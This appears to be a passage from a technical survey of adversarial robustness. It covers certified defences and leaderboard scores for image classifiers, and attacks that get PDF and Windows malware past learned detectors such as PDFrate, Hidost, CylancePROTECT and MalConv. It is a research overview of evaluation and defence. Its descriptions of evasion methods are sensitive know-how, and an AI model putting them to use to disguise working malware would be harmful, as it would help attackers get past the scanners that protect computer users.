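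Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without tailoring it. Others had built complicated attacks where a simpler one aimed at the weakest component worked better. Some had combined their idea with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either part, when it was weaker than adversarial training alone.

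### What a sound evaluation includes

These failures, together with the advice of Carlini and colleagues, suggest what to look for in a test of a new defence:

- **A precise threat model.** The attacker knows the whole defence. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the model's answers. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output does not.
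- **An attack built for this defence.** It should target the complete system, including any step that cleans the image, and maximise a quantity that really does rise as the attack gets closer to success.
- **Enough effort.** On MNIST, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against 40 attack steps from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points.
- **Attacks that don't use the gradient.** The gradient is probably misleading if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, if one step beats many, or if random search finds errors that the gradient search missed.
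- **Larger changes.** The attack's success rate should rise with the permitted change and eventually reach 100%.

The last check can expose an impossible result. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 to pixel values that range from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 0.5 can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

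### A guarantee from noisy copies

Even a careful evaluation shows only that known attacks fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, using a method called randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and takes the majority answer. Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the winning class to a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies. If $p_A$ is more than one half, no change smaller than

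$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the majority. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares.

The proof rests on the fact that moving the image moves its whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, and most of the votes stay the same. The attacker gains most if the network's boundary is flat and lies straight across the direction of the move. A move of size $\|\delta\|$ then reduces the winning share to

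$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half until $\|\delta\|$ reaches $R$. With a boundary of any other shape, the winning class loses no more votes than this, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the network labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "dog". That sample might be a lucky one, so the defender uses a statistical lower limit: with 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 98.6%. The guaranteed radius is

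$$R = 0.25 \times 2.20 = 0.55$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An attacker could use up the radius of 0.55 by changing one value by 0.55, or by changing every value by about 0.01 ($0.55/\sqrt{3072}$), which is about 2.5 brightness steps. A change of 8 steps to every value has a total size of 1.74, so the guarantee doesn't cover every attack within the limit that Mądry and colleagues used.

Classifying one picture also took 10,000 runs of the network. Even if the network had given all 10,000 noisy copies the same label, the radius would have been only about 0.80. More noise would allow a larger radius but make the pictures harder to recognise.

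The guarantee is that the answer won't change, not that it is right. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack", by Ghiasi and colleagues, that uses changes larger than the certified radius but still too subtle for people to notice. The altered image gets a wrong label and a misleading certificate, so a certificate is not evidence that an image is free of tampering.

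### Scores in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores most models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly both without an attack and under every attack in the set. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each test. CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but they are divided into 100 classes.

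| Test | Permitted change per value | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017. But the best model still misclassifies 24.7% of the test images, either unaltered or after a permitted change, so an attacker who can use any image would need to try only about four on average.

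Comparing robust models with the best ordinary ones exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the two often have different designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less on ImageNet.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and at least two papers report higher ImageNet scores than the leaderboard's best. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy for a very large model trained on a web-scale collection of images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

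Small differences between scores warrant caution. All three models in the table use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a method applied after adversarial training. It removes small disturbances inside the network by replacing any value close to that feature's average with the average. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%. Like rounding, it also makes the gradient zero wherever it acts. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't need gradients, which would catch the crudest kind of gradient hiding, but a gain of only 1.6 points should also be tested with an attack designed for the method. RobustBench's maintainers welcome such tests as a complement to AutoAttack.

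Pan, Tang and colleagues warn in *Rethinking RobustBench* that many leading models train on huge sets of synthetic images, which may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

### Would larger models and more data close the gap?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scale could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted the results to a formula:

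$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. This version assumes perfect synthetic images, and $B$ and $E$ are larger for worse ones.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A model less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. A larger run reached 73.71%, the record that MeanSparse later improved.

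The long-range prediction is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is roughly a hundred million times the computation used in all the experiments behind the prediction, so the exact figure deserves little trust. A better training method could also change the prediction's constants.

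To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 altered images that the best model got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images no longer matched their labels, even though the attack had stayed within the 8-step limit. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

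Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from a fault in the test. Removing the 727 images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the estimated human score on the same images is 96.46%, so most of the gap is real. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three people who worked on the study and assumes they would have correctly labelled every image the model got right.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 existing models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against black-box attacks such as random changes, masks and image corruptions. Ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. Results from these attacks provide little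 evidence about worst-case changes.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that even robustness to small changes is "largely unsolved" after a decade of work and that many evaluations still lack rigour. For security, this assessment is fair despite the progress on CIFAR-10, since an attacker can concentrate on the images that the classifier still gets wrong. Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic about language models, where researchers can't easily define a successful attack or limit what the attacker may write. They acknowledge the opposing view that progress looks slower only because the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones.

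### What a limit on pixel changes leaves out

A robustness score applies only to the kind and size of change tested. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstood changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet model scored 71.0% when the test limited the change to each pixel value, but only 46.7% when it limited the sum of all the changes.

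Many harmless-looking edits exceed all of these limits. People would hardly notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white. That is a change of 255 brightness steps, and the limit in the CIFAR-10 test is 8.

A limit on the size of the change is even less realistic for malware, because two programs can do the same thing while differing in almost every byte.

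## PDF malware made to resemble harmless files

An attacker can add a hundred pages to a malicious PDF without changing the damage it does when someone opens it. PDFs became a standard test case for evasion because researchers can edit them piece by piece, and because public detectors and Contagio, a public archive of real malicious files, were available.

### What detectors measure in a PDF

A PDF is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. The objects refer to one another, and following these references from a root object gives a tree. Malicious PDFs typically contain a script that exploits a bug in the program that opens the file, often to download more malware.

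Most of the research concerns two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate was a public website that scored any PDF that someone uploaded. As Šrndić and Laskov (2014) explain in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, PDFrate computed 202 features from the file's raw bytes, including the number of fonts, the length of the author's name and the positions of certain keywords. It passed these to 1,000 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions learned from examples. The score was the share of trees that voted "malicious".

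Hidost uses a PDF's tree of objects. Each feature is a path from the root to an object, such as Root/Pages, and is 1 if the file contains that path and 0 if it doesn't. According to Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, its designers used the 6,087 paths that appeared in at least 1,000 of 658,763 files. They also tested Hidost against the strongest disguise they could think of, which raised the number of malicious files it missed only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

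Both detectors were about 99% accurate or better on ordinary test files. But many of their features reflect the habits of malware authors rather than anything the malware needs to work. Malicious PDFs often contain no fonts, for example, because their authors don't bother to include any text.

### Why adding is easier than deleting

Programs can save changes to a PDF by appending new objects to the end of the file, so anyone can add pages or comments to a malicious PDF without changing the malicious part. *PDF-Malware* (2021) describes a very simple attack based on this. The researchers added empty objects to malicious files until each had about as many objects as a normal document, and more than 98% of the files got past a neural network they had trained on the Contagio dataset.

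Deleting an object from a PDF is riskier than adding one, because other objects may refer to it and the malicious script may need it to run. Early studies therefore assumed that an attacker could only add content. Under that assumption, an attacker facing a detector that counts keywords can raise a count but never lower one.

### A gradient attack that only adds

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built this restriction into a gradient attack. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits them with the first evasion attack based on optimisation. Their target was a simpler detector than PDFrate or Hidost, and its features were counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker solves

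$$\min_x\; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(x,\,x_i)/h} \quad\text{subject to}\quad x \ge x^0,\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ lists the keyword counts of the original malicious file, $x$ lists the counts after the attack, and $g$ is the detector's score. The distance $d$ is the total difference between two lists of counts. The attacker may not lower any count and may add at most $d_{\max}$ keywords.

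The sum measures how closely the altered file resembles known harmless files $x_1$ to $x_n$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $h = 10$, the value used in the experiments, a harmless file that differs from the altered file by 10 keywords contributes $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and one that differs by 50 contributes 0.007. The search therefore moves towards regions where many harmless files lie close together.

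An attacker who only lowers $g$ can run into two problems. The score may be almost flat around the malicious file, so the gradient gives no useful direction. The search may also reach keyword combinations that no real file has. The training data does little to determine the score for such files, so a substitute model may give one a low score while the real detector blocks it. The two models are more likely to agree near real harmless files.

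Biggio and colleagues trained detectors on files from Contagio and the web, and set each threshold to block 0.5% of harmless files. Detectors that used a weighted sum almost always missed the malware after the attack added 5 to 10 keywords, even when the attack didn't use the density term (the sum in the formula). The gradient of such a detector is the same everywhere, so the attack added the keyword with the most helpful weight until that keyword's count reached a limit of 100, then moved to the next. The density term slowed this attack by making the search less direct.

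Neural networks seemed much more robust until the researchers added the density term, which gave the search a direction to follow where the score was flat. This was an early case of a hidden gradient making a model look robust. The attacks also worked nearly as well when the attacker had only a substitute model trained on 100 files.

Xu and colleagues point out that this study altered lists of numbers and never built the corresponding files. Biggio and colleagues considered building the files straightforward for keyword counts, but it can be much harder for other features.

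### Attacking the PDFrate website

Šrndić and Laskov built real files and submitted them to PDFrate. They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, 97 of which it scored as 100% malicious. They knew 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and could change 68, including 33 that they could only increase. They inserted text in a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate searches. A separate analysis service, Wepawet, confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

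They used two attacks. The first copied as many features as possible from a harmless file into the malicious one. It repeated this with 30 harmless files for each malicious file and kept the version that a substitute model rated most harmless. The second was the gradient attack by Biggio and colleagues. The table shows the median PDFrate score after the more successful attack at each level of attacker knowledge.

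| What the attacker knew | Median score |
|---|---|
| Features | 34% |
| Features and type of model | 37% |
| Features and training data | 29% |
| Features, type of model and training data | 28% |

Attackers needed to know little more than some of the features. Knowing the type of model didn't help by itself, partly because decision trees have no useful gradient and the researchers used only the copying attack in that case. PDFrate had no official threshold, but at 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed as harmless in every row.

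Real PDF files, in problem space, could not always match the targets that the gradient attack computed in feature space. In one case, the target file size was −426,760 bytes. The finished file was 26,782 bytes, and several other features also differed from their targets because changing one feature often changes others.

This gap also weakened an attack that PDFrate's designers had considered, which set the most important features to random values typical of harmless files. The attack sharply reduced accuracy when the researchers changed only the feature values, but had little effect when they built real files.

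PDFrate's designers had proposed retraining it on malicious examples altered as they expected attackers to alter them. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked against the expected attack, but the retrained detector's accuracy was below 10% against their copying attack. Retraining on the copying attack restored its accuracy, so the defender had to predict which attack would be used.

### Evolving a disguise

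EvadeML, an attack by Xu and colleagues, queries the detector for scores and uses them to guide a genetic search, which repeatedly makes random changes to a PDF and keeps the most promising results. It doesn't need the gradient or exact knowledge of the detector's features.

EvadeML starts with 48 altered copies of a malicious file. Each change deletes an object, inserts one from a harmless file, or replaces an object with one from a harmless file. EvadeML opens every copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with an old version of Adobe's PDF reader, and checks that the copy still tries to contact the same internet addresses as the original. It discards copies that don't, favours those with lower detector scores, and changes the remaining copies again for up to 20 rounds. It also tries sequences of changes that worked on earlier files.

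The attacker can try deleting parts of a file because the sandbox check shows whether the malware still works. Of the 2,859 disguised files that evaded Hidost, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them, and the rest did both. Some of the removed objects had seemed essential, but PDF readers can open the files without them.

EvadeML evaded both detectors with modified versions of all 500 starting files. On one desktop computer, it took an average of 16 minutes per file against a local copy of PDFrate and 5 minutes against Hidost. Inserting a single page object disguised 155 of the files from PDFrate. In another example, new pages added 70 fonts to a file that had none, and its score fell from 0.998 to 0.43. Setting only the font count back to zero would have raised the score by 0.39.

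Of the 500 files altered to evade Hidost, 388 also evaded PDFrate, but only two of those altered to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost. An attacker without access to PDFrate could therefore have gotten most of the files past it by testing them against Hidost instead.

These success rates are based on a narrow sample of 500 files from an archive of 10,980. The others were left out mostly because they showed no network activity in the sandbox, and the 500 exploited only two bugs. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) also found, in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, that EvadeML's code had calculated Hidost's features incorrectly. With the error fixed, EvadeML still disguised 84% of their test files from the same version of Hidost.

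Hiding the scores would make EvadeML's search much harder, but *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes EvadeHC, which needs only the detector's verdict. EvadeHC counts how many random changes it takes before the detector passes a file and how many before the malware stops working, and uses these counts to measure progress. It also evaded both detectors with every file tested.

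### Features that the malware must keep

Tong and colleagues looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change without breaking the malware. They deleted each object from a malicious file and ran the result in a sandbox. If the file stopped behaving maliciously, they replaced the object with a harmless one and tested it again. A feature counted as conserved for that file only if both changes broke the malware. They then combined the results from many files.

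Only 8 of the 6,087 paths in the original Hidost were conserved, including the path to a script that runs when the file opens. Ordinary statistical selection doesn't reliably find conserved paths, because harmless files may have them too. When the researchers used a standard method to select the eight most useful paths, only three were conserved.

A detector that used only the eight conserved paths resisted EvadeML completely. But when its threshold allowed 4% false positives, it missed 11% of ordinary malware, so it would be impractical. The researchers instead kept all the features and used adversarial training. For each malicious file $x_M$, the simulated attacker looked for

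$$\min_x\; f(x) + \lambda\sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i = x_{M,i}\ \text{for every conserved feature } i$$

where $f$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ sets the cost of each change. Without the condition, the simulated attacker could "evade" the detector by deleting the malicious script, and the detector would waste effort learning to block files that do no harm.

The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files EvadeML failed to disguise. Tong and colleagues also tested a later version of Hidost that merges similar paths into 961 features.

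| Training | Original Hidost | Later Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 2 |
| On files made by EvadeML | 96 | 98 |
| On altered features | 62 | 70 |
| On altered features, with conserved ones fixed | 87 | 100 |

Training on EvadeML's own files failed against other attacks, though it looks like the best or nearly the best choice here. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most of the detectors trained on EvadeML's files every time. Detectors trained with conserved features fixed caught all of MalGAN's files. Their accuracy on ordinary files was almost unchanged, with a slight loss at the lowest false positive rates.

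A conserved feature is useful only if the detector can recognise it. In one test, Tong and colleagues wrote important keywords in an alternative form that PDF readers can decode but their copy of PDFrate could not. A detector that used only conserved features missed every file, but one trained on all the features, with the conserved ones held fixed, still caught 98%. Another attack, reverse mimicry, puts a malicious script inside a harmless PDF. It got some files past both versions of Hidost by using paths that neither version counted.

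### Proving that some disguises will fail

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) sought certified robustness against attackers who could change only a limited number of branches of a PDF's tree structure. A branch is everything below one of the 42 objects directly under the root. Adding a thousand pages changes only the Pages branch, so it counts as one change.

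Such a proof is simple for a weighted sum. Suppose a malicious file scores 5, the threshold is 3, and the file lacks two features in one branch, with weights of −0.5 and −1. Adding both lowers the score only to 3.5, which is still above the threshold, so no addition to that branch can get the file through. For a neural network, Chen and colleagues calculated the range of values that each layer could produce and trained the network to keep the worst possible result on the malicious side. These calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a successful attack exists.

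The table shows the false positive rate and the share of malicious test files with a proof against each kind of change.

| Training | False positives | Additions to one branch | Deletions from one branch | Additions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 0% | 90.25% | 0% |
| Against changes to one branch | 0.56% | 91.86% | 99.68% | 0% |
| Also against additions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.00% | 99.03% | 88.99% |

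A scanner that checks a million harmless files a day would raise about 700 false alarms with ordinary training, 5,600 with the one-branch guarantees and 18,900 with all three. Even the highest of these false positive rates, about 1.9%, is far below the rate of as much as 85% that Chen and colleagues report for an earlier attempt at adversarial training on Contagio.

The proofs don't cover an attacker who breaks the limits. An improved EvadeML eventually got every file past the detector with one-branch guarantees, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary detector. Reverse mimicry evaded the same detector much more easily. The detector missed all 250 of these files because the attack starts with a harmless file, and the proofs cover only changes to malicious ones. The detector with all three guarantees caught 50.8% of them. It still caught 44% of the files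 after the researchers designed an attack specifically for it and ran that attack for three weeks.

A simpler defence is a detector whose score can never fall when someone adds an object. Chen and colleagues tested this too, and adding objects was not enough to evade it. But an attack that moved the malicious script to another part of the file and deleted other objects evaded one such detector every time, with at most 10 feature changes.

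### A more accurate detector in 2025

The detector in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) may avoid many of the false alarms raised by earlier robust detectors. It translates each object in a PDF into simplified code, uses a language model to turn that code into numbers, and analyses these together with the references between objects. It caught every file from the strongest tested attack that produced working malware, with a false positive rate of 0.07%. Earlier detectors with similar robustness had a rate 71 times as high, or about 5%, according to the paper.

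This is a large improvement for anyone running a scanner, but it was measured only against particular attacks and does not prove resistance to others. The detector trained on EvadeML's files also looked strong until Tong and colleagues tried a different attack.

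## Windows malware and a commercial antivirus product

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Australian security company Skylight Cyber, showed that text from a popular computer game could get known malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product. BlackBerry had bought the product's maker that year for $1.4 billion. Skylight Cyber added the text to the file without changing the malicious code, much as spammers add innocent words to an advertisement.

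CylancePROTECT relied mainly on a neural network that scored programs from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). The network used 7,000 features, and many of them depended on which pieces of text the file contained. Anyone can add text to a file without breaking the program, but most of the other features are hard to change without breaking it.

A second mechanism could override the network. It compared each program with a list of exceptions that covered a few dozen families of software, including the game. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had added the list to correct the network's mistakes on particular programs. The attack didn't use the list directly, because a malicious file would have had to resemble the game in thousands of features. But the list gave Skylight Cyber a reason to examine the game, because Cylance might also have retrained the network to accept it. The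 network might then have learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that a file was harmless.

Adding the text raised the score of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, from −852 to 999. This confirmed the bias, but not the guess about how it arose. The attack also worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a wider test of 384 malicious files, the best version got 340 (88.54%) past the network. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) gives about 84% for the same number of files. Skylight Cyber also ran altered programs on virtual machines with the product switched on, and the product didn't stop them.

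### What the company disputed

BlackBerry (2019) replied three days later that the attack was "not a universal bypass" and got around only one component of the product in certain circumstances. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the attack succeeded in 50% of the company's own tests. Cylance may have tested different files, so both rates could be right. At either rate, an attacker would need to try only a few malicious programs to find one that evaded detection.

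The company's fix added tamper checks to the feature-extraction software, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that SE Labs, a testing company BlackBerry had approached, had altered malware in the same way and in others, and that the updated CylancePROTECT had caught every file. The next day, Skylight Cyber said the attack still worked on the home edition and that the firm couldn't check the business edition. These statements don't contradict each other because they concern different editions.

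The two sides also disagreed about how hard the underlying problem was to fix. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that retraining wouldn't take long. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, replied that the bias was there because the product had been raising false alarms on games, and that removing it could bring the false alarms back.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular text and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It based this judgment on attacks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence about whether program files were as easy to manipulate. Skylight Cyber did not test any other company's product. In *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the danger depends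 on how much weight a product gives its model, and that some rivals relied on their models too little to be at risk.

### Reading a file and watching it run

The network that Skylight Cyber fooled used static detection, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic detection runs the program, usually in a sandbox, and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which computers it contacts. Static detection needs little enough time and equipment to check every file, but it can only use what is visible in the file. Dynamic detection needs more of both, and malware can check for a sandbox and avoid doing anything harmful inside it.

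Malware authors were evading static detection long before it used machine learning. Traditional scanners look for signatures, such as exact byte sequences from known malware, and changing one byte can be enough to break a match. According to Skylight Cyber, recognising a copy of Mimikatz with a single byte changed was enough to put Cylance ahead of more than half of its rivals.

Packing hides almost all of a program's original code and text from a static scanner. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a short routine that restores it when it runs, so the scanner finds that routine and a block of scrambled data. This works against both signatures and learned detectors, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about a model's weights. The Cylance attack hid nothing and instead added text that made the model rate the file as safer, so it would have been useless against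 a scanner that ignored that text.

Packing leaves its own traces, because compressed data looks nearly random. Many learned detectors measure this randomness, including one attacked in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020). But harmless programs can also contain compressed data, so a detector can't simply block everything that looks random. Packing doesn't change what a program does once it unpacks itself, so dynamic detection may still catch it.

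### Why added bytes can outweigh the malware

Some detectors don't use features chosen by people. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, introduced MalConv, a neural network that takes the raw bytes of a Windows program as its input. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes its design. MalConv reads up to two megabytes, turns each byte into eight numbers learned in training, and divides the file into windows of 500 bytes. It then applies 128 filters, each of which responds to a different pattern. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response from any window:

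$$h_j = \max_w r_j(w)$$

Here $r_j(w)$ is the response of filter $j$ to window $w$. The last layers combine the 128 values of $h_j$ into a probability that the file is malware.

Suppose, to simplify, that the last layers compute a weighted sum. One filter responds to a pattern that is common in harmless programs and has a weight of −4. Its strongest response to a certain malicious file is 0.2. If the attacker adds 500 bytes that produce a response of 0.9, the score falls by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, even though the new bytes are at the end of the file and never run. Adding bytes can't lower any filter's strongest response, so the filters that respond to malicious patterns still raise the score at least as much as before. The attack therefore works only if the model lowers the score for signs of harmlessness, as Cylance's did.

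Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, used the gradient to choose the added bytes. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a byte has to be one of 256 values, and neighbouring values may mean quite different things. They therefore calculated the gradient in the space of eight numbers that represents each byte. Let $z$ be the position of the current byte in that space, $n$ the direction that lowers the malware probability fastest, and $m_i$ the position of byte value $i$. For every possible value, they calculated

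$$t_i = n\cdot(m_i - z), \qquad d_i = \|m_i - (z + t_i n)\|$$

The first number, $t_i$, is how far the value lies in the helpful direction, and the second, $d_i$, is how far it lies off to the side. For each added byte in turn, they chose the value with the smallest $d_i$ among those with a positive $t_i$. They made up to 20 passes over the added bytes.

With 10,000 added bytes, 60% of 200 malicious files evaded the network, while random bytes had little effect. The addition was at most 1% of the million bytes that this version of MalConv read, but that million includes padding for short files, so some programs grew by a larger share. A 100,000-byte program would have grown by 10%. The researchers trained their network on fewer files than Raff and colleagues had, which may have made it easier to fool, and it caught only about 85% of unaltered malware. They didn't report running the altered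 programs, relying instead on the fact that bytes added after the end of a program don't affect its code.

The end of the file was also a poor place to attack. The gradient was much larger near the beginning, because every file has bytes there and only long files have bytes further on. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) evaded MalConv by changing only a few tens of bytes in the header, the opening part of the file that describes the program. Research on raw bytes has since moved to Transformers, the design behind large language models, as in *Bytes to Threats* (2026). Transformers combine information across a file differently from MalConv, so the 60% rate for MalConv may not apply to them.

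### Searching without the parameters

Query attacks also work on Windows malware. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* describes one that inserts pieces of harmless programs into the malware. The attack minimises the detector's score plus a penalty for the amount of added data, to find a small addition that evades detection.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) tried eight black-box attacks on each of 200 malicious files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The detectors used EMBER, a standard set of static features. At least one attack succeeded for 18% of the files against a neural network and for 25% against gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. Every file evaded a detector that compared each program with the most similar ones in its training data.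 The attack tools were designed to keep programs working, but the researchers didn't report running the altered files. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 60% for MalConv, because the targets differed and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

Public contests test a detector harder because independent attackers try to beat it. TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge* describes a 2019 contest with one track for creating adversarial examples and another for classifying them correctly. The same team won both. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, the winning defence in a contest run by Microsoft. PEberus combined several different models, so that a change that fooled one wouldn't necessarily fool the others. It also added a stateful defence, which takes earlier submissions into account and can notice the many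 similar files that an attacker has to submit when searching by trial and error. PEberus resisted a variety of attacks in the contest.

### Borrowed imports

A Windows program contains a list of the operating-system functions it may call, known as its imports. A text editor and a program that encrypts a disk tend to import different functions, so imports are useful to a static detector. An attacker can add imports that the malware never uses.

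In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) used such additions to make malware resemble a particular kind of harmless software. They collected 3,799 programs in six classes, malware and five kinds of harmless software (office, development, multimedia, security and administration tools). Their detector combined four models and used only the programs' imports. The attacker knew the features and had similar training data, but didn't know the detector's parameters.

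For each malicious program, the attack picked the harmless class that the program most resembled. A neural network then ranked the missing imports by how much they would help the program pass as that class. The attack could add imports but not remove them. The table shows the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Imports added | Chosen by the attack | Most common in the target class | Chosen at random |
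|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Without any additions, the detector caught 87.5% of the malware. Of the programs that evaded it after 20 additions, it assigned 99% to the intended class. The result for 20 imports varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

All of these figures come from changing lists of features. Dautartas and colleagues also built ten real files, each with 50 added imports, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with about 71 security engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3. They conclude that commercial engines rely partly on imports, but the test had no control files with random imports or some other harmless change. Known malware often matches a signature, and rebuilding the files may have broken the match,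 so the added imports may explain only part of the drop. At least 12 engines still flagged every file. The researchers designed the changes to keep the malware working but didn't report running the altered files.

### Changing what a program does

Unused imports and appended text shouldn't affect a detector that watches the program run. To fool such a detector, malware has to behave differently while still doing its damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) points out that replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads it would change what the program does, so it makes little sense to call the swap "small". Attackers usually add calls instead of replacing them.

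*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) attacks two neural networks that classify programs by the sequence of operating-system calls they make. The attack inserts extra calls where they lower the malware score most. When the researchers altered only the recorded sequences, up to 99% of them evaded the first network. In one collection of malware, evasion took an average of 27 extra calls, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

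Real malware is harder to disguise because it doesn't make the same calls every time. Its behaviour can depend on the network, the timing and the other programs on the computer, so additions planned for one run may be misplaced in the next. Tarallo therefore ran each program five times before planning the changes. One version of the attack planned for the longest recorded run, and the other looked for additions that worked for all five. The researchers then altered the programs and ran each one five more times. An attack counted as successful only if the detector classified the new run as harmless.

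| Limit on added calls | Functions available to the attacker | Longest run | All runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fewer than 10 | 99% | 89% |
| 5% | Any number | 60% | 87% |
| 20% | Any number | 57% | 75% |
| 120% | Any number | 57% | 65% |

The 99% in the first row is 72 of 73 runs in the most restricted setting. Planning for all the runs worked better in every other row. These were white-box attacks. When the researchers tested the altered programs on the second network, which the attack hadn't used, 47% to 63% of the runs evaded it. But that network couldn't reliably recognise the original malware at its recommended threshold, so they moved the threshold until it flagged between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs, which is too many false alarms for a usable detector.

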